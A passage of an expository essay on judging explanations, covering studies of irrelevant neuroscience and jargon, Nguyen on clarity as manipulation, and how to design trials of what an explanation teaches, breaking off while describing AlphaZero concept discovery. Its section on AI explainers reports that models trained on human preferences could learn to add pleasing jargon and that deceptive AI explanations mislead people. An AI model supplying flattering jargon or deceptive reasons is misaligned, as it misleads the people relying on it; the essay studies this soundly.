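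Eighty-one novices, 22 students on a cognitive neuroscience course and 48 experts rated how satisfying each explanation was, from −3 to +3. All three groups rated the good explanations above the circular ones. The irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of the circular explanations, but not the experts'. Experts found the good explanations less satisfying with the neuroscience than without it. The students were more attracted to the neuroscience than the novices were, so a little training did not prevent this effect.

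In *Critiquing a Classic*, a blog post for *Discover* magazine, Neuroskeptic admired the experiment but thought it showed less than people assumed. The explanations with neuroscience were longer, and each gave two accounts of the finding instead of one, so either difference might have impressed people. Neuroskeptic suggested adding a "double psychology" version, with extra psychology in place of the neuroscience. The three groups may also have differed in ways other than their knowledge of the brain.

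### Why neuroscience appeals

Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, ran a similar comparison. They padded some explanations with superfluous psychology and shortened some of those containing neuroscience, so that explanations with and without neuroscience each came in a long and a short form. Length and neuroscience separately raised ratings by a little over 0.2 points each on the seven-point scale. People rated good explanations about 0.7 points higher than circular ones, so adding either length or neuroscience made up for about a third of that difference.

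In the next experiment, participants saw a good and a circular explanation side by side and chose the more satisfying one, or said that the two were equal. They picked the good one in 63.5% of trials when neither contained neuroscience, in 72% when both did, and in 51.7% when only the circular one did. Most of this drop came from undergraduates, many of whom gave the brain as a reason for their choice. Others recognized that the neuroscience added nothing, including one who wrote that mentioning the frontal lobe "just states where the processing is occurring".

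A third experiment compared technical terms such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe" with plain ones such as "brain scans". Explanations with either kind of term scored higher than explanations without neuroscience, and scores did not differ between the two kinds.

Weisberg and her colleagues were left with four possible reasons for the appeal of neuroscience. People may doubt that psychology is a real science, and so welcome anything that makes it look like one. They may think of the mind as separate from the brain, and so be struck by any sign that the two are connected. They may take the brain activity for an additional cause. Or they may like reductive explanations, which explain something in terms of a more basic science, as when a biologist explains a disease by its chemistry.

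If people like reduction in general, adding irrelevant chemistry to a biological explanation should make it seem better. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested this in 2016 and found that, across several sciences, people rated explanations higher when they included irrelevant reductive information. Later attempts to repeat the result have gone badly. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a failed attempt in a collection of student projects. On its own this is weak evidence, because the students also failed to find a clear difference between good and bad explanations. That was one of the strongest effects in the original study, so their test could easily have missed a smaller one.

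*Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues, 2025) reports results that are harder to dismiss. In three preregistered online experiments, with materials similar and sometimes identical to those of earlier studies, the researchers found no effect of reductive information on satisfaction. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than psychologists thought, or may be changing over time. An examiner should therefore not assume that every appeal to a more basic science will sway people.

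### Filling a gap with a word

A more promising account starts from what a circular explanation leaves out. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. One topic was why some candy gives off light when you crush it. The circular explanation was that crushing the candy can produce visible light, and another version added that "charged leptons collide". The complete explanation included the missing steps: crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, the electricity discharges, and something absorbs the energy and releases it as light.

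The researchers added jargon to some explanations and replaced ordinary words with jargon in others. The table shows how much average ratings differed from those for the same explanation in plain language. Differences of 0.10 or less are not statistically significant.

| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replacing plain words |
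|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo think that people notice the gap in a plain circular explanation, but assume that an unfamiliar term fills it. Participants did report fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon, and this accounted for much of the rise in satisfaction. Meaningless invented words, such as "dryholysis" (a scrambled "hydrolysis"), also made them more satisfying.

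This seems to conflict with the 2015 finding that technical terms added nothing, but Weisberg and her colleagues added their terms to explanations that already mentioned the brain. If a plain reference to brain scans is enough to make people think that the gap has been filled, technical names for the scans would have no further effect.

Cruz and Lombrozo think people may be rational to find such explanations attractive. A reader may know that she doesn't understand "base excision repair mechanisms" but reasonably expect that some expert does, so the term serves as a placeholder for the expert's explanation. This is a fair defence of her trust, but she still can't use the placeholder to work out a new case.

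Liquin and Lombrozo (2022), in *Motivated to learn*, found that people were satisfied with an explanation to the extent that they thought they had learned something useful from it. This feeling of having learned also fully explained why they preferred explanations with reductive detail that added no information. What they had actually learned mattered much less. In one experiment, 396 people read a textbook explanation and answered four multiple-choice questions about it, and their scores did not predict their satisfaction. That test was crude, and the researchers had not measured what participants already knew. In another experiment, people who were more satisfied could reproduce the explanation somewhat more accurately, but the link was weak. Those who remembered nothing had rated their satisfaction only about half a point lower on average.

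### How much the effect matters

There is weaker evidence that pictures of the brain make an explanation more persuasive than that words about the brain do. In 2008 David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that people rated the reasoning in articles about brain research more highly when a brain image accompanied them. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, failed to extend this finding, so they repeated the original study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. Combining all the data, they concluded that a brain image has little or no influence. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, also found little support for the idea. They add that a scan can carry relevant information, so a reader who is persuaded by one is not necessarily being misled.

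In a meta-analysis first published in 2023, Bennett and McLaughlin pooled 60 experiments from 28 publications, with about 13,800 participants, on how irrelevant neuroscience affects people's judgments. They found a mild effect that was very unlikely to be due to chance but varied a lot between studies. It was stronger for text than for brain images, and stronger when people rated their satisfaction or their own understanding than when they gave jury verdicts or judged how convincing something was.

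That last difference is a problem for an examiner who hands out a questionnaire. Irrelevant neuroscience has the most effect on the kind of question she would most naturally ask, such as "Are you satisfied with this explanation?" and "Do you understand it now?" She can't count on people to notice a useless sentence when they see the same material with and without it, because the effect was stronger in studies that let them compare.

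The newer experiments by Väth and her colleagues show how much the result depends on the item and the audience. Over more than a decade, 887 biology and biochemistry students at Göttingen each rated one of the curse-of-knowledge explanations from −2 to +2 during a lecture on good scientific practice. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the circular one scored about zero either way. The students' ratings resembled those of the 2008 experts more than those of the novices, perhaps because the lecture had made them wary. But they all rated the same item, and results from single years varied so much that a clear pattern appeared only after about 400 students.

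The researchers then tested 430 people online with all 18 items. Neuroscience raised the ratings of people with little expertise, and this effect shrank as expertise increased. The researchers had moved the neuroscience into its own sentence, which may have weakened the effect. In the 2015 experiments, neuroscience did little or nothing to raise the ratings of the one item with that layout, and several participants said the brain information was not connected to the rest of the explanation.

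In the online study, people were also not very good at recognising circular explanations. On the scale from −3 to +3, they gave good explanations an average of 0.89 and circular ones 0.20. Even some experienced academics rated a mere restatement +2 or +3. An examiner who worries only about neuroscience could miss this more basic problem.

### Clarity as a signal to stop

In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues, like Keil, that we use a feeling of clarity as a signal that we have inquired enough. Nguyen adds that someone hostile can exploit this habit by giving us the feeling early, so that we stop inquiring before we find the flaws in what they have told us.

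When we understand something, we can sort its parts into categories, see how they are connected, produce new explanations and pass them on to others. Nguyen thinks a manipulator who wants to fake the feeling of understanding will therefore build a system of thought that makes all of this feel easy. The manipulator has an advantage over an honest explainer, because she doesn't have to fit the system to the facts.

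One of Nguyen's examples is the conspiracy theory. A believer can use the plot to explain almost anything, including the lack of evidence for the plot. She can restate the theory in her own words and apply it to new events, so she would do well on several of Hills's six abilities if the examiner marked her answers against the theory. Nguyen's other example is the numerical scores that bureaucracies use. A single score lets officials rank schools in seconds and defend the ranking to anyone, even if the score leaves out much of what makes a school good.

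The experiments on neuroscience support only part of this argument. They show that an irrelevant sentence can make people feel that they understand better, but the effect is mild, and most people still prefer good explanations to circular ones. If manipulators could do no more than this, we would have little to fear from them. However, the researchers only added a sentence or two to a short text, and didn't try to make it as seductive as possible. A conspiracy theorist can refine a system for years and drop the versions that don't appeal to an audience. We don't know whether this produces much larger effects, and experiments on single paragraphs can't settle the question.

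There is also some evidence against the claim that satisfaction stops inquiry. Liquin and Lombrozo asked people how curious they were about a question before and after reading the answer. Curiosity fell on average, but it fell no further among those who found the answer more satisfying. The more satisfied people were, the more they wanted to know about related questions. Someone who was satisfied by the explanation of why dinosaurs swallowed stones, for example, was likely to be more curious about how much of the stomach the stones took up.

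Nguyen could reply that this is the wrong kind of curiosity. A reader who asks how much room the stones took up has already accepted that dinosaurs swallowed them for the reason given. She is exploring the explanation rather than checking it, and a conspiracy theory also encourages plenty of exploring. This reply seems right to me, but it narrows Nguyen's claim.

When an explanation feels clear, people may be less willing to question it, even if they remain just as interested in the subject. A researcher could test this by giving people a flawed explanation, varying how clear it feels, and counting how many look for the flaw. Until this is tested, an examiner shouldn't assume that a learner who asks eager questions has checked what she heard.

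### Explanations written by AI

A language model can produce any of these features when asked, and may also do so unasked. Cruz and Lombrozo point out that developers train models partly on what people like, but people who want to understand something need explanations that teach them. If readers reward jargon in poor explanations, a model could learn to supply it, and readers might not notice because they would be getting what they prefer. This is a prediction, because none of the nine experiments involved AI explainers.

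Valdemar Danry and colleagues studied explanations written by a language model. They showed people true and false news headlines with an AI system's verdict on each, and some people also saw the system's reasons. When the verdict was wrong, a deceptive explanation changed people's beliefs more than the verdict alone did. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. People were less easily misled when the reason given did not logically support the verdict. That fits the finding that people can often detect a circular explanation, but noticing bad logic doesn't help against a false explanation whose logic is valid.

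In June 2026 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Both studies measured what people believed or did, not what they understood. A person may change her mind because she understood a good argument or because a bad one impressed her, and her new opinion looks the same either way. The results still show that an examiner can't treat people's agreement with an AI explainer as evidence that its explanation gave them understanding. The neuroscience experiments measured satisfaction, which is also different from understanding. Of the experiments described here, only Liquin and Lombrozo's tested what people had learned from an explanation, and those mostly tested memory.

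In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued that scientists who rely on AI tools may think they understand more than they do. One danger is the illusion of explanatory depth. Another is that scientists may believe they are exploring every hypothesis worth testing when they are exploring only those that suit the tools. They may also think an AI tool has no point of view, although it reflects the data and the people behind it. Messeri and Crockett drew on earlier research about how people think, and did not measure these illusions in scientists who use AI. Their article gives good reasons to do so, but it doesn't show how common the illusions are.

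### Checks an examiner can apply

An examiner who suspects that a sentence is only decoration can test this by giving some learners the full explanation and others a version without the sentence, then asking both groups the same transfer questions. Suppose the account of the slow clock includes the claim that "thermal imaging reveals heightened lattice vibration in the rod". If learners are less satisfied without this sentence but predict the clock's behaviour just as well, it made the explanation more attractive but no more useful for those questions. If she instead deletes the statement that a longer pendulum takes longer to swing, learners who didn't already know this should make mistakes.

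The result of deleting a sentence depends on the learners and the questions they are asked. Clockmakers would lose nothing if the examiner deleted the statement about pendulums, because they already know it. A good account of lattice vibration might be useless for predicting whether this clock will gain or lose time, but necessary for explaining why steel expands. The examiner therefore has to decide what the explanation is for before she judges a sentence unnecessary. She also can't learn from deletion whether the remaining sentences are true.

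A tester with only one learner can ask a question that a complete explanation would answer and a circular one would not. Someone who has heard that the clock runs slow because "summer conditions impair its timekeeping" can't say whether a wooden rod would help. After Cruz and Lombrozo had people attempt a question of this kind, the advantage in satisfaction that jargon gave circular explanations shrank by about 0.4 points but did not disappear. A learner's failure to answer is therefore better evidence about the explanation than any change in how the learner feels about it.

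The examiner can also ask the learner to explain the topic herself, without the technical terms. When Cruz and Lombrozo asked people to write their own explanations, they became less satisfied with the jargon-filled originals. In a subsample analysed more closely, about 78% of the explanations that people wrote after reading jargon contained none of it. These people's ratings of how well they could explain the topic were not reliably related to how good others judged their explanations to be when they gave the ratings before writing, but were related when they gave them afterwards. So if the examiner wants a confidence rating, she should ask for it after the learner has tried to explain.

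When a learner repeats a term from the explanation, the examiner can ask what would be different if the claim it appears in were false. A learner who says the rod's "lattice vibration" slows the clock should be able to say what would happen if the vibration stayed the same all year. If she can't, the term is probably a placeholder for something she hasn't understood.

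## How to test what an explanation taught

A learner who can't say what "lattice vibration" does to the clock has shown the examiner one gap. To find out how much people gain from an explanation, the examiner has to compare groups of learners, because someone who answers well may have known the answers already, learned them from the test or looked them up. The procedure below deals with these possibilities in order:

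1. Measure what learners can do before they hear the explanation.
2. Assign them at random to receive the explanation or something else.
3. Give the explanation.
4. Remove access to the explainer.
5. Set transfer questions.
6. Test again after a delay.

Researchers sometimes leave out a step to save time or money, and each omission leaves a different doubt about the result.

### Measuring the baseline

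A pretest keeps the examiner from crediting the explanation with what learners already knew. She can do without one if she randomly assigns several hundred people to groups, because any clockmakers among them will probably be spread about evenly. If the groups are small, chance could put most of the clockmakers in one group, so she needs pretest scores to adjust for the difference.

A pretest can change what people learn. In *When Pretesting Fails to Enhance Learning*, Hausman and Rhodes (2018) gave some people a pretest before they read a passage and gave others none. People who had seen factual questions beforehand did better on the same questions afterwards. Conceptual pretest questions did not improve conceptual learning, and people were more likely to repeat their mistakes on conceptual questions than on factual ones. So an examiner who asks the same questions before and after an explanation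 may partly be measuring what learners remember from the pretest, including their own wrong answers.

She can avoid this by writing two equally hard versions of the test. Half the learners take version A first and version B later, and the other half do the reverse. She can also skip the pretest for a random half of each group and see whether these learners score differently at the end.

### Assigning learners at random

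Testing one group before and after the explanation would be simpler, but people often improve for other reasons. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who studied without AI improved by about one standard deviation in a single session. Students with access to AI improved by about a quarter more. If the researchers had tested only the students with AI, they might have credited AI with the whole improvement.

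Comparing people who chose to read an explanation with people who didn't isn't a reliable test of what it taught, because the readers may have been more motivated or more able from the start. If the examiner assigns people to the two groups at random, the groups will differ at the start only by chance, and she can calculate how large that difference is likely to be.

This protection weakens when people drop out. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a trial with students preparing for GCSE science exams, which pupils in England take at about 16. Of the 929 students who took the pretest, 644 took the final test. The trial lost 33.2% of the control group, which revised as usual, and 27.7% of the group with an AI tutor.

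Suppose 50 learners would average 8 out of 20 on the final test. If the weakest ten, who would average 3, don't come back, the other 40 will average 9.25. An explanation could look better because the people it confused dropped out. The examiner should report how many people left each group and compare their pretest scores with those of the people who stayed. She should also count everyone in the group she assigned them to, even if they never finished reading the explanation.

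### What the control group should receive

The meaning of the result depends on what the control group gets instead of the explanation. For the slow clock, one group could read nothing. Another could read a text of the same length about who made the clock, what its parts are called and how to wind it. A third could get answers without reasons, such as "This clock loses time in summer" and "Raising the bob makes it run faster".

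| Control group | What the comparison rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No text | Learners improved only because they took the test twice or picked something up elsewhere | They may have benefited from spending time on the subject |
| Text of equal length, without reasons | They improved only because they spent time reading about clocks or felt that someone was taking an interest in them | They may have needed only the answers |
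| Bare answers | They needed only the answers | They may have benefited from the longer reading time |

An examiner who can run only one control group should usually give that group bare answers, because an explanation differs from a list of facts by giving reasons. But the last two groups work best together, since each addresses the doubt the other leaves.

The bare-answer group is useful only if the test includes new questions. In *Explanation feedback is better than correct answer feedback for promoting transfer* (Butler, Godbole and Marsh, 2012), people read passages and answered short questions about the concepts in them. After each question, they saw the correct answer, an explanation of it, or nothing. Two days later, those who had seen explanations did no better on the same questions than those who had seen only the answers, but did better on new transfer questions. Most earlier studies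 had only repeated the original questions, which may be why they found so little benefit from anything beyond the correct answer.

If learners can talk to the explainer and practise with it, the examiner needs another control group that practises alone. *StudentBench* (2026) compares AI tutors with human ones on questions from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. It had no group of students who practised alone, so we can't tell from its results how much the AI tutor added to practice. In *ChatGPT in education*, Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025) found that mismatched or poorly described control groups were a general weakness of research on learning with ChatGPT, and concluded that nobody could yet confidently attribute the reported gains to the chatbot.

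### Removing access to the explainer

If learners can consult the explainer during the test, their scores may reflect its knowledge rather than their own. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares students' mathematics scores before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. On word problems, which students could easily give to a chatbot, scores rose after the release on unsupervised tests but fell on supervised ones. The unsupervised scores alone would have wrongly suggested that students had improved.

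Telling learners not to use the explainer is easier than supervising them but less reliable. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, students who had studied with AI were more likely to break the rules on a later test that forbade it.

An examiner who wants to know whether learners can use a written explanation may let them keep it during the test. She then can't blame a wrong answer on forgetting. But to find out what they can do on their own, she has to take the text away.

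### How the choice of questions decides the result

Whether students seem to understand physics depends a lot on the questions they are asked. In *Confessions of a converted lecturer*, Mazur (2007) describes teaching introductory physics at Harvard from 1984. His students did well on problems he considered difficult and gave him good ratings, so he thought the course was working. In 1990 he read articles by Ibrahim Halloun and David Hestenes about students who could recite Newton's third law and use it in calculations but did not understand it. The law says that when two things push on each other, the forces are equal and opposite. Many students believed that when a heavy truck hits a light car, the truck exerts the larger force.

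Mazur gave Halloun and Hestenes's test to his own class. One student asked whether to answer according to what he had taught them or "by the way I think about these things". The class did hardly better on the test than on their midterm exam, which Mazur had thought was far harder.

He then put two problems about simple electrical circuits in the same exam. One asked what would happen when someone closed a switch, which students could answer without calculating. The other required them to set up and solve two equations. Most physicists would call the first problem easier, but 39% of the students did substantially worse on it, while only 9% did worse on the calculation. Some got full marks for the calculation and none for the switch problem. More than 40% of the class thought that closing the switch would not change the current through the battery. Mazur concluded that students had memorised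 recipes for solving standard problems. If he had set only the calculation, he would have had no reason to doubt his lectures.

*Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) presents an improved version of the test. In its 29 multiple-choice questions about force and motion, students choose between Newton's account and common-sense alternatives. For example, many people think that a thrown ball keeps moving because the throw gave it a supply of force, which gradually runs out. The wrong options include such beliefs, so a teacher can often tell from a wrong answer what the student thinks.

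Most physics professors thought the inventory's questions too trivial to be informative until they saw their own students' scores. In a regular course at Arizona State University, the average score rose only from 52% to 63%. Seven professors there, some using the older test, ended with nearly the same class average, so the choice of lecturer seemed to matter little. Hestenes and colleagues warn that students with only moderate scores on the inventory may still get good grades in physics.

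The inventory can also give wrong results. Swackhamer interviewed 20 students about their answers and found that they fairly often chose the right option for a wrong reason, but rarely chose a wrong option when they understood the relevant idea. Hestenes and colleagues therefore treat any score below about 80% as an upper limit on what a student understands. They also found that students could get one question right by assuming that the larger force always wins, a misconception the inventory is supposed to detect.

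An examiner can find such questions by trying them on people who hold the misconception. Suppose a learner thinks damp air slows the clock in summer. If she lives somewhere with damp summers, she will correctly predict that the clock loses time in August. A question about a hot, dry room would reveal her mistake, because she would expect the clock to keep good time there.

The examiner also has to decide how different the new questions should be. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) measures transfer by whether students who got help with a question on one topic could then answer the question on the next topic. This is convenient because the course already contains the questions. The researchers compared these students with others who had answered the earlier question correctly and so received no help. The students without help were probably stronger to begin with,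 so the comparison can show whether the tutored students had caught up, but not what the tutoring caused.

### Normalised gain and Hake's survey

Courses with different students are hard to compare by how many points they gain, because a class that starts at 80% can gain at most 20. Physics teachers often use the normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that a class achieves. With scores in percent, the formula is:

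normalised gain = (post − pre) / (100 − pre)

A class that goes from 40% to 70% has gained 30 of a possible 60 points, so its normalised gain is 0.5. A class that goes from 80% to 90% also has a normalised gain of 0.5.

In *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods*, Hake used this measure to compare 62 introductory physics courses with a total of 6,542 students. Each course had used the Force Concept Inventory or its predecessor. In traditional courses, students mostly listened to lectures, followed set instructions in the laboratory and solved standard problems. In interactive courses, they spent much of their time on activities that gave them immediate feedback through discussion with classmates or teachers.

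| Type of course | Courses | Students | Average normalised gain | Standard deviation between courses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 14 | 2,084 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Interactive | 48 | 4,458 | 0.48 | 0.14 |

All the traditional courses had normalised gains below 0.3, as did seven of the interactive ones. No course reached 0.7. Classes with higher pretest scores tended to gain fewer points and to finish higher, but their pretest scores were almost unrelated to their normalised gains (a correlation of 0.02). Normalised gain is therefore a fairer way to compare courses than points gained or final scores. Students in interactive courses also generally did better on a separate test of problem-solving, so the extra attention to concepts did not seem to make them worse at calculation.

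Hake asked teachers to send him their results and did not assign anyone at random. He acknowledges that teachers with good results were more likely to respond. He also relied on their word that they had not taught to the test and that students had taken the pretest seriously. (Students who don't try on the pretest make the later gain look bigger.) Comparing courses at the same institution reduces some of these problems. Hake made six such comparisons, and the interactive courses were ahead by 0.23 to 0.33 in all of them. But teachers who try new methods may differ from their colleagues in other ways. The Harvard experiment, which randomly assigned students to a lecture or to group work, gives better evidence that the method made a difference, though it covered only two topics.

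Normalised gain works badly for individual students who start near the top of the scale. A student who drops from 96% to 92%, perhaps through one careless slip, has a normalised gain of −1, because she lost four points and could have gained only four. Normalised gain also can't replace a control group, because a class can improve for reasons other than the teaching.

### Testing again after a delay

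Learners may do well right after an explanation but soon forget it. In Harvard Magazine's *Eric Mazur on new interactive teaching techniques*, Mazur says that two months after the final exam of a traditional physics course, people "are back to where they were before taking the course". An examiner who tested them only at the final exam would have thought the course had succeeded.

How long to wait before testing depends on how long the learner needs the ability. Butler and colleagues waited two days. *StudentBench* measured only immediate gains, partly because AI systems improve so quickly that the tutors might be out of date before a long study ended. That is reasonable for comparing current products, but we don't know whether the students could still answer the questions a few months later.

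A delayed test alone would take less work than two tests, but the examiner couldn't tell whether someone with a low score had forgotten the explanation or never grasped it. Two tests would let her distinguish these cases, but the first gives learners some extra practice, so she should use new questions for the second.

### How many questions to ask

Even with well-chosen questions, a learner can be lucky. Suppose the examiner has a large pool of questions about the clock, and the learner would get 95% of them right. If the examiner draws questions at random, the learner's chance of getting n right in a row is 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 questions and 4.8% for 59. So if a learner answers 59 random questions correctly, the examiner can exclude an accuracy below 95% with 95% confidence, because a less accurate learner would do this less than 5% of the time.

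Manufacturers use the same calculation to decide how many items to test from a production line. Quality Digest gives the general formula:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Here C is the confidence we want, R is the lowest accuracy we will accept and ln is the natural logarithm. With C and R both set to 0.95, the formula gives 58.4, which we round up to 59. The examiner has to choose the number of questions in advance, because if she keeps asking until she gets a run of 59 right answers, a weaker learner will eventually produce one. To allow one mistake, she needs 93 questions.

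Detecting a rare misconception takes far more questions. If a misconception affects one question in a thousand, a test of 59 random questions will miss it 94% of the time. To have a 95% chance of detecting it, the examiner needs about 3,000 questions, or roughly 3 divided by the share of questions affected. By the same reasoning, a perfect score on 29 random questions would rule out only an accuracy below about 90%.

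An examiner who suspects a particular misconception can find it much faster by asking about it directly. Suppose one in 500 questions in the pool is about the thermometer, and a learner gets half of those wrong because she thinks the thermometer affects the clock. A question drawn at random has a one in a thousand chance of revealing the misconception, but five questions about the thermometer have a 97% chance. Bieger and Thórisson recommend covering every part of the subject and every connection between parts, rather than just drawing questions at random. This also shows the examiner which part a learner has misunderstood, but it lacks the guarantee that comes with random questions and won't reveal a mistake about a connection the examiner hasn't thought of.

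If she is testing the explanation and not one learner, she can also spread the questions over many people. A hundred learners who each answer 30 random questions give her 3,000 answers. If the explanation gave them all the same misconception, she will probably see it even if it affects few questions. She could still miss a misconception that only one of them has.

### A formal definition of understanding

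Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, turn this kind of test into a definition of understanding that applies to both people and machines. They start with a scope, which is a set of questions together with how likely each one is to come up. Every answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and an answer that scores 0 counts as ridiculous. Someone understands the scope if two things are true:

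- Her average score over all the questions would be at least a passing grade, such as 0.7.
- Her chance of giving a ridiculous answer to a random question is negligible.

"I don't know" would score badly as an answer to 1 + 1, but it could be the best answer to a problem nobody has solved.

The rule about ridiculous answers is needed because a high average score can hide them. A learner might score 0.9 on the clock but occasionally say that it will slow down if someone warms the thermometer with a hand. We would then doubt that she understood the clock, however good her other answers were. Leyton-Brown and Shoham allow rare ridiculous answers, because people who understand a subject have occasional lapses and no finite test could prove that a learner never gives one. They suggest setting the limit by deciding how long a test she should get through without a ridiculous answer. If she should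 have a 95% chance of getting through 100 questions, the limit is about one ridiculous answer in 2,000.

Examiners can't ask every question in a large scope, so they ask a random sample and calculate how low or high the true values could plausibly be. For example, if a learner averages 0.9 on 100 questions, the examiner can be 95% confident that her true average is above 0.81, which is comfortably more than the passing grade. The rule about ridiculous answers takes many more questions to check. If she gives none in 1,000 questions, her true rate could still be 3 in 1,000, which is six times the limit. By the same calculation as for the run of 59, she would need to answer about 5,800 questions without a ridiculous answer to show that she is within the limit. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest roughly 1,000 questions for the average and 10,000 for ridiculous answers. They admit that no school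 test could be this long. Testing an AI system this way would also be expensive, because paying people $10 to assess each of 10,000 answers would cost $100,000.

Asking for explanations can reduce the number of questions needed. If a learner says exactly how she reached an answer, she has in effect answered every other question that the same method covers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham imagine a scope split evenly between multiplication and literature questions. Once the learner has given a correct method for multiplying, the examiner can ask only about literature. Each literature question then replaces up to four questions from the full scope when estimating the average score, and about two when estimating the rate of ridiculous answers. In general, if the methods cover a share p of the scope, the number of questions needed falls by a factor of between 1/(1 − p) and 1/(1 − p)².

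This works only if the learner really used the method she described and would apply it reliably to every question it covers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham state both assumptions and call the second "even more optimistic". People who know how to multiply still make mistakes, and a learner could recite the right method for the clock after guessing the answer. The explanation also has to be a definite procedure, such as a calculation or computer code, because a vague one doesn't determine how she would answer the next question. An examiner could check by asking a few random questions that the method is supposed to cover. The examiner would lose some of the saving but would no longer have to take the learner's word.

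Leyton-Brown and Shoham think that looking inside a learner tells us nothing useful beyond how well the learner answers. An examiner can use their test without sharing this view. Her harder problem is choosing what the test should cover. Leyton-Brown and Shoham note that whoever writes the questions may leave out things that seem too obvious to ask, and the test would miss any failure there. The examiner must also recognise right answers, which she may be unable to do when the explainer knows more than she does.

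### An invented trial

The following trial and its numbers are invented. An examiner randomly assigns 200 people to four groups of 50. One group reads an explanation of why the clock runs slow in summer, and the others get the three alternatives described earlier. Everyone takes a supervised test of 20 transfer questions before reading, straight afterwards and two weeks later, with different questions each time. At the last test, they also answer ten "familiar" questions, whose answers appeared in both the explanation and the list of bare answers. Nobody drops out. The table gives the average number of correct answers.

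| Group | Transfer, before (of 20) | Transfer, straight after (of 20) | Transfer, two weeks later (of 20) | Familiar questions, two weeks later (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 6.0 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 8.1 |
| Bare answers | 6.0 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| Text of equal length | 6.0 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| No text | 6.0 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 4.1 |

After two weeks, the explanation group answers 4.8 more transfer questions than at the start. Its score has risen from 30% to 54%, a normalised gain of 24/70, or 0.34. But the group with no text has also gained 1.3 questions, probably because people have become used to this kind of question (a practice effect). To check this, the examiner can run the trial again with some people who skip the earlier tests. If they don't show this improvement, that would confirm the practice effect.

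The group that read a text of equal length did about as well as the group that read nothing, so time spent reading about clocks made little difference. The bare answers helped slightly. The examiner measures what the reasons added by comparing the score with reasons, 10.8, to the score with bare answers, 8.0, a difference of 2.8 questions.

She then asks whether chance could explain this difference. Suppose individual scores in each group have a standard deviation of 4. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance if she repeated the trial, is 4 × √(1/50 + 1/50), or 0.8. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the difference, from 1.2 to 4.4. Because zero is well outside this range, she can conclude that the reasons helped people answer new questions.

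She can't conclude that the learners now understand the clock, because they still get almost half the transfer questions wrong. She should also look at individual scores, because an average of 10.8 could mean that most people scored near 11, or that nearly half scored about 15 and the rest about 7. In the second case, the explanation may have worked well for people with some background in physics and badly for everyone else.

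Memorising would show up as a gap between the last two columns. The bare-answers group did as well as the explanation group on the familiar questions but much worse on the transfer questions. If the explanation group had only memorised what they read, their transfer scores would have been as low as the bare-answers group's.

A leak is harder to spot, because it can raise transfer scores too. Suppose the examiner had used half of the transfer questions in an earlier trial, and someone had passed them on to the explanation group. The group's score of 10.8 might then come from 7.2 right answers on the ten old questions and only 3.6 on ten new ones of equal difficulty. The other groups would do about equally well on the old and new questions. On the new questions, the explanation group would do no better than the people who had read nothing.

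The pattern of answers can also show that a test has leaked. Hestenes and colleagues say the clearest sign is a whole class choosing the same wrong answer, which could happen if the students had memorised an answer key containing a mistake. Hake looked for students whose scores on the inventory did not fit their other grades. Neither check would detect a student with good grades who had memorised a correct key, so the examiner should keep some questions that nobody outside the trial has seen.

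## What trials with AI teachers have found

The examiner in that invented trial knows how the clock works, so she can mark the answers herself. A trial is harder to run when the teacher is better at the subject than anyone who could mark the test. Researchers have come closest to running such a trial in board games, where programs have been stronger than the best human players for years.

The most direct attempt has been in chess. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to teach four grandmasters ideas taken from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it could have picked up ideas that people had missed. The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according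 to the acknowledgements of an earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

### Finding ideas inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network estimates who is winning and which moves are promising, and the search follows the promising moves several turns ahead and selects a line of play. As the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, with 16,384 in one of the layers the researchers used.

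They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space of numbers. A direction is another list of 16,384 numbers, used as weights. Multiplying each of a position's numbers by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

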